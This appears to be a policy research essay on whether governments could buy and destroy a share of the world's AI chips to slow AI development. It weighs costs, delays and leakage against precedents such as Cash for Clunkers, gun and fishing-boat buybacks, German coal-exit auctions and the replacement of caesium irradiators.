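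The chips waiting for electricity are mostly new, and their owners plan to use them. If the wait is six months, the owner loses six months' rental income but still has a chip with years of life left. If the wait is several years, selling makes sense, but a company that has electricity available will pay close to full price. A scheme could buy these chips cheaply only if electricity were scarce everywhere at once.

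A data centre can also have power and working chips but too few customers. At September's rents, an H100 rented only 20 per cent of the time, instead of 80, makes about $1,300 a year after costs, and it would start losing money the following year. Its owner should be willing to sell. But the chip is worth this little only in that building or to that company, and there are other ways to find customers for it. This year xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, agreed to rent all of its Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis to Anthropic, a direct competitor. Colossus 1 had about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and the deal, which also covers part of a second site, is worth up to $15 billion a year.

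China is the country most often accused of building AI data centres that stand half empty. It is hard to establish how empty they are, but China's total compute limits how much they can add to the global surplus. Chip Briefing's *Weekly*, quoting the New York Times, puts Chinese companies' compute at about 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Using customs records, Epoch estimates that China has a larger share, about 10 per cent of AI compute since 2022, including the chips it makes itself. Smuggling probably explains much of the difference. If China has 10 per cent of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents and half are idle, its surplus is a million. If it has 5 per cent and a quarter are idle, its surplus is about 250,000.

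Even a million would be a useful amount for a buyback, and some of these chips may be cheap. For example, sites that use Huawei's chips can't easily sell them to American cloud companies. But the Chinese government is trying to catch up with the United States despite export controls, and a buyback would require it to let companies destroy compute it might soon need.

The shortage has left very little surplus in the everyday sense of chips that nobody wants. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), demand for tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) appears to be growing much faster than supply. This could change. In the autumn, AI stocks fell sharply as investors began to doubt that heavily indebted data-centre companies could earn enough to justify their borrowing. If several of those companies went bankrupt and their lenders had to sell hundreds of thousands of chips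 at once, a government could probably buy them at a large discount. Having the money and legal authority ready beforehand would help it compete with other buyers.

### The price of a tenth of the stock

Without a crash, a scheme has to pay what working chips are worth. Buying a tenth of the stock of 42 million H100-equivalents would cost about $105 billion at $25,000 each. Epoch's figures for individual chips are typically uncertain by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. If the same is true of the total stock, the cost would be between about $70 billion and $160 billion.

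This is a lot of money, but little compared with what the industry spends. Epoch expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, so a tenth of the stock would cost about as much as five or six weeks of that spending. OpenAI alone expected to spend $50 billion on compute this year. So the surplus exists in the sense of the first premise. A rich government, or several governments together, could afford to buy a tenth of the world's AI compute from willing owners.

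The scheme would have to buy much more than old, unwanted chips. All the A100s sold since 2022 would provide less than a tenth of the amount needed. To get the rest from the next-oldest Nvidia generation, the scheme would have to buy about 90% of the H100s and H200s Nvidia had sold by October 2025.

The price would also rise as the scheme bought more chips. Owners willing to accept the least would sell first, leaving those who want more. With fewer chips left to rent, rents would go up, which would raise the lowest price the remaining owners would accept. $25,000 is a guess at what a typical H100 owner would accept today, and the last owner to sell might hold out for twice as much.

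It also matters which tenth of the chips the scheme buys. The five developers with the most compute were probably using less than half of the world's operating total at the end of 2025. Much of the rest was used to recommend videos, place advertisements or run smaller models. A buyer who mainly worries about the most advanced models could spend $105 billion and retire mostly chips that had been doing other work. The leading developers would pay higher rents for chips, but they can afford them better than anyone else.

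### How much time it buys

If the stock doubles every nine months, the effect of retiring part of it can be expressed as a delay. Removing a share *f* leaves 1 − *f*, which has to grow by a factor of 1/(1 − *f*) to return to the original size. That takes 9 × log₂(1/(1 − *f*)) months, or about 1.4 months if a tenth is retired.

The formula assumes that growth starts again from the smaller base, which would be roughly right if cloud companies paid for new chips entirely out of what their existing ones earned. But factories don't produce fewer chips next month because a government has destroyed some old ones. If they go on delivering exactly as planned, the stock returns to its former size after 9 × log₂(1 + *f*) months, or about 1.2 months if a tenth of the chips are destroyed. The two assumptions give very different results for larger shares.

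| Share retired | H100-equivalents retired | Cost at $25,000 each | Delay if growth restarts from the smaller base | Delay if factories deliver as planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.2 million | $105 billion | 1.4 months | 1.2 months |
| 25% | 10.5 million | $260 billion | 3.7 months | 2.9 months |
| 50% | 21 million | $525 billion | 9 months | 5.3 months |
| 90% | 38 million | $945 billion | 30 months | 8.3 months |

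If factories keep to their plans, the delay also shrinks over time. Nine months after a tenth of the stock is retired, the world has about 80 million H100-equivalents instead of 84 million, which puts it 20 days behind. After three years, it is less than three days behind.

Both calculations favor the scheme because they assume that every retired chip would have stayed in use and that nobody spends the payment on a new one. All the delays would be twice as long if the stock took 18 months to double instead of nine, and Epoch warns that rapid growth in spending is not guaranteed after 2026. A buyback would therefore cause the longest delay when the industry was already slowing down.

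To keep the stock a tenth smaller than it would otherwise be, a government would have to keep buying a tenth of the compute that factories add. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, the government would have to retire another 6.3 million H100-equivalents in the first year after the initial purchase and about 16 million in the second. Even if the price per H100-equivalent fell by 23 per cent a year, in line with the usual improvement in chips, this would cost about $120 billion in the first year and $230 billion in the second.

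## When giving something up reduces the total

Buying a tenth of the world's AI chips would cause a delay of about six weeks at best, because some of the government's payments may not reduce the total number of chips. Owners may hand over chips they were about to scrap, or use the money to buy replacements. Once people expect a buyback, some may also buy chips they wouldn't otherwise have bought.

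### Counting the net reduction

One formula covers all of these leaks:

net reduction = S × u × (1 − r) − A

S is the capacity that owners surrender. Additionality, u, is the share of S that would have stayed in use without the scheme, and r is the share of that portion that somebody replaces because of the scheme. A is the capacity that people buy because they expect a payment.

In a made-up example, owners surrender 100,000 H100-equivalents, of which 60 per cent would have stayed in use, and they replace 30 per cent of that useful capacity. Other people buy and keep an extra 10,000 H100-equivalents because they hope for a second round of payments. The net reduction is 100,000 × 0.6 × 0.7 − 10,000 = 32,000, or about a third of the 100,000 that the government would probably announce.

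Even 32,000 may be too high, because old and new chips count equally toward it. An old chip might have two years left and a new one five. A fairer unit is the chip-year, or one H100-equivalent running for one year.

| | Change in capacity | Years of use | Change in chip-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrendered chips that would have stayed in use | −60,000 | 2 | −120,000 |
| Replacements | +18,000 | 5 | +90,000 |
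| Chips bought in the hope of a second round | +10,000 | 5 | +50,000 |
| Total | −32,000 | | +20,000 |

By this count, the scheme increases the total. Even if nobody buys chips in anticipation of it, the scheme stops reducing the total once r reaches the old chips' remaining life divided by the new chips' life, which here is 2/5, or 40 per cent.

The table overstates the chip-years that replacements add if owners only bring forward purchases they would have made anyway. An owner who would have replaced an old chip in two years, but does it today, adds two chip-years rather than five. The replacements then add only 36,000 chip-years, and the scheme reduces the total by 34,000.

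The result also depends on how fast the world's stock of compute grows. If it grows two and a half times a year, a chip's share of the total next year will be only 40 per cent of its share this year. Weighted by share, two years of an old chip are worth 1.4 years at today's level, and five years of a new chip only about 1.65. The scheme in the table would then remove 84,000 weighted chip-years and add 46,000. The weighted count is probably better for someone who wants to slow the leading developers over the next year or two. Scher and colleagues, who care about the absolute number of unmonitored chips, would have more reason to use the unweighted count.

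### Which owners accept a low offer

The value of u depends on who volunteers, and economists have studied this most closely for old cars. Cars built before 1980 were a small part of the American fleet but produced much of some kinds of pollution, according to Resources for the Future's *Will speeding the retirement of old cars improve air quality*. States wanted to buy and scrap these cars, and so did polluting companies that hoped to earn credits for the emissions they prevented.

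An experimental programme in Delaware offered $500 to owners of selected pre-1980 cars and surveyed them about the car's condition, value and use. In *Determinants of Participation in Accelerated Vehicle-Retirement Programs*, Alberini, Harrington and McConnell (1995) modelled how long an owner keeps a car before scrapping it and used the programme's data to estimate who takes part. They warned that the price would probably affect which kinds of owner came forward as well as how many. Their follow-up, *Estimating an Emissions Supply Function from Accelerated Vehicle Retirement Programs* (1996), linked the lowest price each owner would accept to how long the car was expected to last.

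In a car scrappage scheme, an owner whose car will fail its next inspection will gladly take $500 for it, because it is worth little to them, while the owner of a similar car with five good years left will refuse. Economists call this adverse selection, meaning that the offer attracts the items least worth buying. It also makes the number of cars scrapped a poor measure of success, since a scheme could scrap many cars that had only a few months left. Resources for the Future concluded that the cost-effectiveness of these programmes depends partly on how the cars they attract differ from the rest of the old fleet.

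Fishing boat buybacks have the same problem. A government that expects to get only less productive boats will set a low price, and at that price only the owners of such boats will sell. *Fisheries Buybacks* describes how both sides can get stuck this way, and suggests offering a higher price, setting prices over several rounds, or letting owners submit bids.

Suppose a government offers $9,000 for any working H100. At September's rents, an H100 earns about that much in six months after costs, so the offer would mainly attract owners who expected to switch the chip off within half a year. Each payment would remove at most half a chip-year. An offer of $25,000 would attract a typical owner whose chip had two years left, but the government would also have to pay $25,000 to every owner who was about to switch their chip off.

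A government can judge the condition of a chip more easily than that of a car, because chips of the same model are nearly identical and an inspector can test whether one runs at full speed. But the inspector can't see the owner's plans. The owner may already plan to remove a working H100 next month to free up its electricity for a newer chip.

But those plans alone don't determine u. If the owner would otherwise have sold the chip to another company, it would have stayed in use, so destroying it reduces the total. While chips are scarce, most working chips that leave one data centre can probably be used in another. The shortage makes chips more expensive to buy, but it also makes buying and retiring them more likely to reduce the total.

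### The American car scheme of 2009

Cash for Clunkers, the best-known scrappage scheme, shows how often a payment goes to people who were about to act anyway. In July and August 2009, the US government paid $3,500 or $4,500 towards a new car if the buyer scrapped an old one that did 18 miles per gallon or less. It spent nearly $3 billion on about 677,000 trades, aiming to help the car industry through a recession and make the nation's cars more fuel-efficient.

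Hoekstra, Puller and West (2017), in *Cash for Corollas*, used the 18-mile limit as a natural experiment. Households whose old car was rated at 18 miles per gallon could get the money, while otherwise similar households with a car rated at 19 could not. Using records for 4.5 million Texas households, they found that those just inside the limit were about half a percentage point more likely to buy a new car during the programme, an increase of more than 50 per cent. By the following April, households just outside the limit had caught up.

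They calculated from the size of the gap and how quickly it closed that 59 per cent of the subsidies went to purchases that buyers would have made in the same two months anyway. The other 41 per cent went to about 276,000 purchases that buyers brought forward by at most eight months.

Mian and Sufi (2010), in *The Effects of Fiscal Stimulus*, used a different method and reached similar conclusions. They compared 957 American cities by how many eligible old cars each had in 2008. Cities with more of them bought more new cars during the programme and fewer afterwards. By March 2010 the difference had almost disappeared, which government economists had expected to take three to five years. The version published in 2012 estimates that the programme led to 370,000 extra purchases, and that lower sales over the next ten months offset most of them.

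Hoekstra and colleagues cite Mian and Sufi's work as finding that 55 per cent of the buyers would have bought anyway. This looks like a slip, because 370,000 of the roughly 678,000 purchases were extra, which leaves 45 per cent that would have happened anyway. Two other studies they cite put the figure at 45 and 33 per cent. The plausible range is wide, but even the lowest estimate means that a third of the money did not affect when people bought.

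These figures are about new cars, so they can't be used directly as values of u in the formula. A family that was going to buy a new car anyway might have sold its old one to somebody who would have driven it for years. In that case, scrapping the old car did take it off the road. The studies are better evidence about timing. An offer that is open for two months attracts people who were already planning to trade something in during those months or soon after. Data-centre companies also plan their upgrades, so a short chip buyback would probably collect many chips that were due to be removed that quarter.

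The programme also required every buyer to replace the old car with a new one, so r was 100 per cent by design, measured by the number of cars. A chip scheme with the same rule wouldn't shrink the stock of chips.

Adding a second aim to a chip scheme would also be risky. The car subsidy required the new car to be fuel-efficient, and many people met that condition by choosing a smaller, cheaper model such as the Toyota Corolla. Hoekstra and colleagues estimate that buyers spent at least $7,600 less per car than they otherwise would have, so a programme intended to support the car industry reduced its revenue by about $5 billion. The environmental benefits were also small, at about $253 per subsidy, while the average subsidy cost taxpayers $4,210.

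### When replacements add to the total

Whether buying a replacement increases the total depends on where it comes from. In an economics textbook, Cowen and Tabarrok consider a buyback of low-quality guns in Washington, D.C. The United States has at least 200 million guns, so dealers can bring more into the city at almost the same price, $84 in their example. If the police start buying guns, dealers bring in more. Residents who still want a gun can get one as cheaply as before, and the number they hold hardly changes.

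A buyback of chips in one country would have the same weakness. If Britain bought and destroyed the chips within its borders, the sellers could order replacements from the factories that supply everyone else. Britain might end up with as many chips as before.

The value of r is different for a worldwide count, because only newly made chips can add to the world's total. While the factories are sold out, an owner who orders 1,000 replacements takes them from another buyer, and the total doesn't rise. For this count, r is therefore the number of extra chips that factories make because of the scheme, as a share of the useful capacity removed. In the first few months, r could be close to zero even if every seller wants to buy again.

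New and repaired chips would replace some of those retired in a buyback. If sellers spent the proceeds of a $105 billion buyback on new chips, they would be spending more than twice what Nvidia's customers paid for its main AI chips in the last quarter of 2025. That would give chipmakers both the money and a reason to expand. Higher chip rents would also persuade other owners to repair chips they would have scrapped, or to run them for another year. How much of this happens would depend on how quickly the industry can build factories and overcome the memory shortage.

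A glut of chips would make the problem worse. A buyback would be cheaper, but many of the chips it bought would have sat idle anyway, and factories with spare capacity could quickly make more. The first two premises are therefore in tension because a glut that makes chips cheaper also makes buying them less useful.

### Buying coal to leave it in the ground

Bård Harstad's *Buy Coal! A Case for Supply-Side Environmental Policy* (2012) proposes a way to stop other suppliers from filling the gap. It considers a group of countries that want to reduce carbon emissions while the rest of the world does nothing. If the group burns less coal, the price falls and other countries burn more. Mining less raises the price, so other countries mine more. Climate economists call this leakage. For policies that cut emissions, most estimates put it at 5 to 25 per cent of the reduction.

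Harstad's solution is for the group to buy foreign coal deposits and leave them untouched, starting with those that are barely worth mining. Suppose coal sells for $100 a tonne, a deposit costs $95 a tonne to mine, and burning a tonne does the group $30 of damage. The owner would make only $5 a tonne from mining, so the group can offer $10 a tonne and both sides gain.

Buying these deposits also makes the seller less responsive to the price. A country with many deposits that cost between $95 and $105 to mine will open some of them when the price rises slightly. Once the group owns them all, a small price increase no longer leads the country to mine more, so the group can reduce its own mining without causing others to increase theirs. In Harstad's model, when countries have made every such trade that benefits both sides, the world mines the efficient amount of coal, even though many countries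 never joined the group.

Old chips that barely earn more than their running costs are a bad purchase on their own, since their owners are about to scrap them and u is close to zero. But if a large scheme pushes up rents, those owners will keep the chips running instead. So u for an old chip depends on the scheme's size, and a government that plans to buy millions of newer chips has some reason to buy the marginal old ones too, before they become profitable again.

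That would close off only a small source of replacements, though, because old chips supply so little of the world's compute. Most replacements would come from factories, so the closer equivalent of an unmined deposit is unused production capacity. A government could pay a chipmaker to leave part of a factory idle, or to make chips for phones instead. David Krueger's proposal to buy out the whole supply chain is the extreme version of this. Because so few companies make advanced chips, a government would have few sellers to deal with, but each could demand a very high price.

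Harstad lists several weaknesses in his own plan, and the most serious for chips is that countries may search for new coal deposits to sell. Chip factories, unlike coal deposits, can be built, so companies could add factories that they hope to be paid not to use. A country may also sell a deposit inside its borders and later nationalise it, which Harstad suggests avoiding by leasing the deposit instead. The same risk applies to idle factories but not to shredded chips.

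### Buying in the hope of being paid

The last term in the formula, A, is the only one that can make the net reduction negative when counting chips alone. Mullin (2001), in *Will gun buyback programs increase the quantity of guns?*, raised this possibility for guns. If buybacks are repeated, a person who buys a gun knows that the police will later buy it back for a fixed sum. The Cato Institute's *Have US gun buyback programs misfired* argues that repeated programmes may permanently lower the cost of owning a gun and lead people to buy more new ones.

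The effect could be large for chips. Suppose a company pays $40,000 for a new chip, runs it for three years and then sells it for $5,000. Three years of use have cost it $35,000, not counting electricity. If the government promises to pay $15,000 for any working chip of that age, the cost falls by nearly 30 per cent, to $25,000, so the promise subsidises buying chips. It also makes chips better collateral, because a lender knows it can get $15,000 for one. Companies that borrow heavily to build data centres might therefore get cheaper loans.

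Fisheries economists have studied this problem in the most depth. Too many boats encourage overfishing, so governments often present buybacks as a rare fishing subsidy that helps conservation. Critics reply that capacity tends to return afterwards, a criticism that Clark, Munro and Sumaila (2005) extended in *Subsidies, buybacks, and sustainable fisheries*. Their later work, *Buyback Subsidies, the Time Consistency Problem, and the ITQ Alternative*, attributes the problem to owners who anticipate the buyback. Someone deciding whether to build a boat can count the future payment as part of its return, so an expected buyback can increase the number of boats.

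The "time consistency problem" is that a government's best plan changes once people have acted on it. Before anyone builds a boat, the government wants owners to believe that it will never pay them to remove one, but once there are too many boats, it wants to pay. Owners who understand this won't believe the earlier promise. Individual transferable quotas give each owner a tradable share of the catch. Clark and colleagues concluded that governments couldn't rely on these quotas to remove the problem completely, even as a substitute for limits on who may enter the fishery.

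Chip buyers face no limit of either kind, apart from export controls. Those hoping for a payment can earn money from their chips until the scheme begins. Few would store a chip unused for five years, because chips lose value quickly. As with replacements, people who buy in anticipation of the scheme can't increase the total much while factories are sold out. The greater danger is that chipmakers include a future buyback in their demand forecasts and build more factories because of it.

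The American car scheme offers little evidence about how owners act when they expect a scheme, because it came with little warning. Mian and Sufi found from Google searches that the public took little interest until June 2009, the month before it began. A chip scheme that several governments had to negotiate would give owners far more warning. That warning could also do harm by giving companies that expect chips to become scarce a reason to order them early. Harstad discusses the equivalent for fuel, the "green paradox", in which owners who expect a tough climate policy extract more before it arrives.

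### Rules that might help

The simplest remedy for a low u is to require proof of recent use. The 2009 scheme accepted only drivable cars that the same owner had insured and registered for the past year. Hoekstra and colleagues say officials seem to have enforced these rules strictly. A chip scheme could ask for a year of usage logs and electricity bills, and test each chip before destroying it.

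Requiring a year of usage records would exclude dead chips, but it wouldn't show whether the owner meant to keep a working chip. An owner could also run an idle H100 on pointless calculations for a year, using about $1,000 of electricity, and then collect $25,000. The requirement would also put off anyone who holds chips illegally. Gun buybacks usually offer anonymity for that reason, as Reuter and Mouzos (2003) explain, and a government can't promise anonymity while asking for a year of records.

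To discourage anticipatory buying, the government could accept only chips bought before the scheme was first discussed publicly. The requirement of a year's ownership served the same purpose for cars. Sales records would make this rule fairly easy to enforce for chips sold through normal channels. But the rule protects only the first scheme, because a buyer who misses the cut-off may still hope to qualify for the next one.

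Governments can try to rule out future buybacks by making a single offer. Reuter and Mouzos note that gun buybacks usually last only weeks or months, partly because of the incentives that a longer programme would create. But many cities repeat them. Reason's *Gun Buybacks Don't Seem To Significantly Lower Gun Crimes or Gun Deaths* reports that only 53 per cent of the cities in one study had held just one, and that Worcester, Massachusetts, had held 14. Cities do this even though *Have U.S. Gun Buyback Programs Misfired?* finds no evidence that buybacks reduce gun crime, so governments would probably repeat a chip buyback that seemed to work.

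The effect of a one-off scheme also soon becomes trivial when the stock of chips is growing fast. To achieve a lasting reduction, a government would have to buy chips every year, and chip owners would learn to expect this, which would encourage people to buy chips. Paying chipmakers to produce less would avoid some of this problem, but it would give them a reason to build capacity that they could later sell.

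Bids would help with adverse selection. Owners could state a price for each chip and how long they expected to use it, and the government would accept the offers that removed the most chip-years per dollar. But owners would exaggerate how long they meant to keep their chips. If the auction had several rounds, they might also hold out for a better price in a later one.

The last remedy is to stop sellers from buying replacements. A seller could sign a contract not to acquire AI chips for two years, and the scheme would still be voluntary because nobody would have to sign. There are so few chipmakers that a government could give each one a list of sellers and ask it to refuse their orders. But a seller could still rent chips from a cloud company or buy them through a subsidiary. And while the factories are sold out, any new chips the seller doesn't buy would go to the next company in the queue.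 The rule reduces the total only when factories have spare capacity.

The scheme would also be more expensive if owners couldn't replace their chips. The price of $25,000 for an H100 assumes that its owner can buy an equivalent chip. Owners who can't will want everything the old chip would have earned. Even if every chip were an H100 from 2023, paying that much would raise the cost of retiring a tenth of the stock from $105 billion to $130 billion.

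## What keeps owners taking part

The third premise is that owners stay in the scheme even though their rivals may not have joined. An owner who has had 1,000 chips shredded can still refuse to hand over the next 1,000, or buy more once a rival pulls ahead. Whether owners stay depends on what the scheme offers them, and on whether the offer still looks good after chip rents, laws or rivals' plans change.

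### Incentives and the reservation price

An H100 from 2023 is worth $31,000 to an owner who has agreed not to buy replacements. That is what the chip would still earn, about $18,500 of it in the next year.

A cash offer has to exceed the lowest price an owner will accept, but it doesn't lower that price. Owners will hold out for more if they expect a better offer later. If an owner expects the scheme to pay $30,000 next year and the chip would earn $18,500 in the meantime, selling today makes sense only for at least $48,500. A government can avoid this by announcing that its offers will fall every year, provided that owners believe it.

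A trade-in suits owners who want a replacement. If the government has new chips on hand, owners avoid the six-month wait, which lowers the price they would accept from about $25,000 to about $16,000, but the total stock of chips doesn't shrink. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, makes access to new chips the main reward for joining a system of oversight. Companies that refused oversight couldn't assemble the huge clusters needed for the largest training runs, and countries without certified regulation couldn't import advanced chips. This would be a powerful incentive, but joining would hardly be voluntary for a company that needs new chips every year to stay in business.

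Subsidised electricity is worth little to chip owners. Free power would save the owner of an H100 about $1,000 a year, and free staff, repairs and space would save another $3,500. These savings might persuade an owner to move a chip to a monitored site, but no owner would destroy a chip that earns $18,500 a year to save $4,500 a year on running another.

Legal protection lowers the price an owner will accept by the expected cost of the legal trouble it prevents. An owner who sees a 10 per cent chance of a $20,000 fine per chip should accept $2,000 less per chip if the scheme removes that risk. Amnesties are aimed at holders of smuggled chips, who have more at stake. Competitors that agree to cut capacity need a different kind of protection, because their agreement may break competition law.

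Reputation mainly motivates small owners to take part. A company that gives up 50,000 chips probably earns more goodwill than a university that gives up 50, but not a thousand times more, so it earns very little per chip.

The threat of a ban can greatly lower a chip's price, especially if the chip is new. Suppose owners see a 50 per cent chance that the government will ban their chips in a year without compensation. An H100 with two years left might lose its second year of income, so its value falls by a fifth, to about $25,000. The value of a B200 with four years left falls by almost a third, from $110,000 to about $76,000. A possible ban three years away would lower the B200's value but not the H100's.

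The remaining incentive is a rival's promise to retire its own chips or weights too. For a company that buys chips mainly to keep up with competitors, that promise could matter more than all the other incentives.

### Two companies

Suppose two AI companies each own a million H100s and each consider destroying 100,000. A company that destroys its chips gives up $3 billion in income, and it loses another $2 billion of business to its rival if the rival keeps its own. But both companies think the race between them is dangerous, and each would value the destruction of 100,000 chips at $2 billion, whoever owned them. The table shows the result for one company.

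| | Rival destroys 100,000 | Rival keeps its chips |
|---|---|---|
| Company destroys 100,000 | +$1 billion | −$3 billion |
| Company keeps its chips | +$4 billion | 0 |

Two owners would each be better off if both destroyed chips. But each does better by keeping its own, whatever the other does, so neither will destroy them without some further incentive.

A fixed payment works here if it exceeds $3 billion per company, or $30,000 per chip. Each company is then better off destroying its chips even if its rival never joins, so neither needs to be convinced of the other's intentions. Paying both companies costs the government a little over $6 billion.

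A conditional pledge could achieve the same result at no cost. Each company signs a contract to destroy 100,000 chips that binds only if the other signs too. A company that signs loses nothing if its rival refuses. If the rival has already signed, signing gains the company $1 billion, while refusing leaves both as they were. Neither company can get the $4 billion from keeping its chips while the rival destroys its own, because neither has to destroy any until both have signed. The contract must be enforceable, which the companies could arrange by delivering their chips to a third party that either shreds them all on the same day or returns them all.

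Payments and pledges can also work better together than alone. If each company valued the destruction of 100,000 chips at only $1 billion, even joint destruction would leave each of them $1 billion worse off, so the pledge alone would fail. A government payment of just over $10,000 per chip would be enough to make the pledge worthwhile, compared with more than $40,000 per chip if there were no pledge.

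The case for conditional pledges gets stronger as falling behind in the race becomes more costly. If it cost $50 billion instead of $2 billion, a company acting alone would want $51 billion for its 100,000 chips, or $510,000 each, which no finance ministry would pay. Joint destruction would still be worth $1 billion to each company, since neither would fall behind. So a fixed payment is enough for owners who treat chips as an investment, like most cloud companies and universities. Owners who use them to compete in the race will probably give them up only if their rivals do too.

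### Doubt about hidden chips

The rival might sign, publicly shred 100,000 chips, and keep another 100,000 in a secret warehouse. The honest company would then have acted alone. If it gains *G* when both sides are honest and loses *L* when only it is, signing makes sense only while the chance that the rival cheats is below *G*/(*G* + *L*).

In the original example that is 1/(1 + 3), or 25 per cent. With $50 billion at stake it is 1/(1 + 51), or about 2 per cent. A small doubt therefore destroys a conditional pledge in the race where companies or countries need one most. A company with such doubts also has a reason to hide some of its own chips, which would make its rival's suspicions correct.

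Destroying the chips in ten batches helps a little, because it limits what a company can lose if a rival stops delivering halfway. It doesn't protect against a rival with a secret reserve of chips, which will deliver every batch on time.

Knowing how many chips the rival started with would help more. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, partly because it is increasingly possible to train a model across many small sites. It says that inspections and cameras could be used immediately where a country allows access, and that whistleblower programmes are promising. Locating chips remotely would need better security on the chips, because anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location.

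A scheme with more than two owners also needs a rule for how many must sign before it takes effect. Five companies own about 71 per cent of the world's AI compute, so nearly any of them could block a pledge that required the owners of 70 per cent of that compute to sign. If the threshold were 60 per cent, a company with 10 per cent could stay out and still benefit. A high threshold can keep an agreement from taking effect for decades. The nuclear test-ban treaty of 1996 needs ratification by 44 named countries and still hasn't entered into force.

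### German coal plants

Germany has combined payments with the threat of forced closure to retire coal plants on a large scale. Its Coal Exit Act of 2020 set up auctions in which owners of hard-coal plants, and later small lignite plants, named the price at which they would stop burning coal. Each winner received the amount it bid. The law set a maximum bid that fell over time, to discourage owners from waiting. From the fifth round, if too few owners volunteered, the regulator would close the oldest plants without compensation. Payments would end after 2023.

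| Round | Maximum bid per megawatt | Capacity sought | Response | Winning bids per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (2020) | €165,000 | 4,000 MW | Too many bids; 4,788 MW accepted | €66,259 on average |
| Third (2021) | €155,000 | 2,480 MW | Too few bids | €102,799 on average |
| Seventh (2023) | €89,000 | 542 MW | Too few bids; about 280 MW accepted | €45,000 to €85,200 |

Competition in the first auction pushed the average price far below the maximum, and the whole round cost about €317 million, according to *Results of first tendering process to reduce the production of electricity* (2020) by Bundesnetzagentur, the German grid regulator. The regulator ranked bids by their price relative to the plant's past emissions, so an owner couldn't win simply by offering a plant that hardly ran. By the third round there was too little competition, and Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of third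 coal phase-out tendering process* (2021) reports that even bids at the maximum of €155,000 succeeded.

Owners also had some room to overcharge. Agora Energiewende's *Coal Phase-Out in Germany* explains that a bidder in the auctions who could guess the highest price likely to win would bid just under it, even if it would have accepted much less. Paying each winner what it bid doesn't prevent this. Still, Hertie School's *Coal phase-out auctions have cost Germany only about 700 million euros* (2023) reports an estimated cost of about €700 million for the first five rounds, which covered 10 gigawatts. That is about €70,000 per megawatt, well under half of the first round's maximum price.

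Then, in 2022, electricity became scarce because Russia cut gas supplies and many French nuclear plants were out of service. German coal plants earned much more than anyone had expected in 2020, but the maximum bid kept falling, as the law required. *How (not) to auction the phase-out of coal*, a critique by the consultancy Frontier Economics, reports that three of the four rounds up to the end of 2022 were undersubscribed and that bids bunched at the maximum. By January 2023, the government had also let 12 units return to the market temporarily, with 4,166 megawatts, or 40 per cent of all the capacity it had bought.

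Germany paid owners to close their coal plants, but it could also order closures without payment when too few owners volunteered. In the last round, described in Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of final coal phase-out tendering process* (2023), offers fell about 262 megawatts short of the government's target. The government ordered the closure of the oldest plant on its list, which had nearly 780 megawatts, and paid its owner nothing. Over all seven rounds, 41 plants with 10.7 gigawatts accepted payment and the regulator closed three others with 1.4 gigawatts. INET Oxford's *Coal phase out auctions are a transparent and cost-effective way* credits the prospect of unpaid closure with encouraging owners to take part. That seems right, but it means Germany's experience is a poor guide to a scheme that isn't backed by a ban.

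For the third time since Germany's coal phase-out began, the regulator has no closures to order this year. Bundesnetzagentur's *Coal phaseout* (2026) attributes this to plants leaving the market without an order, chiefly lignite plants whose closure was already planned. The big lignite companies had separate deals with the government, so the lack of orders may not mean that the earlier payments were unnecessary. Two companies dominated the lignite industry, too few for an auction, so the government negotiated and agreed on €2.6 billion for RWE and €1.75 billion for LEAG. The market for AI chips resembles lignite more than hard coal in this respect. A government that wanted to buy chips from Google and Amazon would have to bargain with them, and the companies would know that it could not rely on an auction instead.

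A chip scheme with a fixed price would have the same timing problem as Germany's. H100 rents rose sharply in 2026, so owners who had agreed in January to sell a batch each quarter at a fixed price would have wanted to leave by summer. Frontier Economics suggests reviewing the maximum bid regularly or linking it to electricity prices, and a chip scheme could link its offer to an index of rents. But the government might then pay the most in the years when the chips were most in demand.

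A government might also want the chips back. According to Clean Energy Wire's *German regulator says no new coal operation bans needed* (2026), the conflict with Iran revived a debate in September 2026 about bringing coal plants out of reserve to lower electricity prices. A government that had stored its AI chips would face the same pressure as soon as a rival country seemed to be ahead. Shredding the chips would avoid this pressure because they could not be brought back.

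### Caesium in hospitals

The American programme to replace caesium irradiators relies on incentives alone and has been very successful. Hospitals use these machines to treat blood before a transfusion, so that the donated cells don't attack the patient's. The radioactive caesium inside could also be used in a dirty bomb, which spreads radiation with ordinary explosives. In 2014, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began offering to help owners switch to X-ray machines (American Nuclear Society, *Last of Cs-137 irradiators removed from South Carolina*, 2026).

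The government removes and disposes of the old machine for free and pays up to half the price of the new one. Sandia National Laboratories' *CIRP Successes to date and efforts to engage U.S. sites* valued the free removal at $100,000 to $200,000 per machine. Hirsch (2025), a presentation by the head of the responsible office, valued it at $500,000. The owner also no longer has to keep dangerous material secure. The programme gave out its limited money in order of application, which encouraged hospitals to decide quickly.

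The Department of Energy (2023) counted about 750 caesium irradiators in use in the United States in 2015. By July 2025, owners had given up or signed contracts to give up 91 per cent of those used for blood and 61 per cent of those used for research. NNSA's *Making America safer* (2026) puts the figure for blood at 94 per cent in February 2026. Congress wants owners to give up all the blood irradiators voluntarily by the end of 2027. That goal doesn't cover research machines, which may partly explain why the figure for research is lower. Researchers may also find X-rays a poorer substitute in some experiments.

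Free disposal seems to be an important part of the offer. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has reported that many owners of disused radioactive sources have little incentive to dispose of them and prefer to store them until the whole facility closes. These owners' reservation price may be below zero, meaning they would pay to be rid of a source if disposal were cheap enough. The same goes for an office with a cupboard full of broken chips, but not for the owner of a working H100.

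The programme also avoids the problem in the two-company example. A hospital loses nothing if the hospital across town keeps its caesium, and the X-ray machine does the same job, so a fixed payment is enough. An AI company has no such substitute, because anything that trained models as well as its current chips would be just as dangerous.

### Russia's weapons uranium

In 1993 the United States agreed to buy 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from dismantled Russian nuclear weapons, over 20 years. That was enough for 20,000 warheads, according to Pavlov and Rybachenkov. Russia diluted the uranium until it was useless for weapons and shipped it to the United States as fuel for power stations. Russia expected to earn about $12 billion, according to GAO (2000), the audit office of the US Congress. That works out to about $600,000 per warhead.

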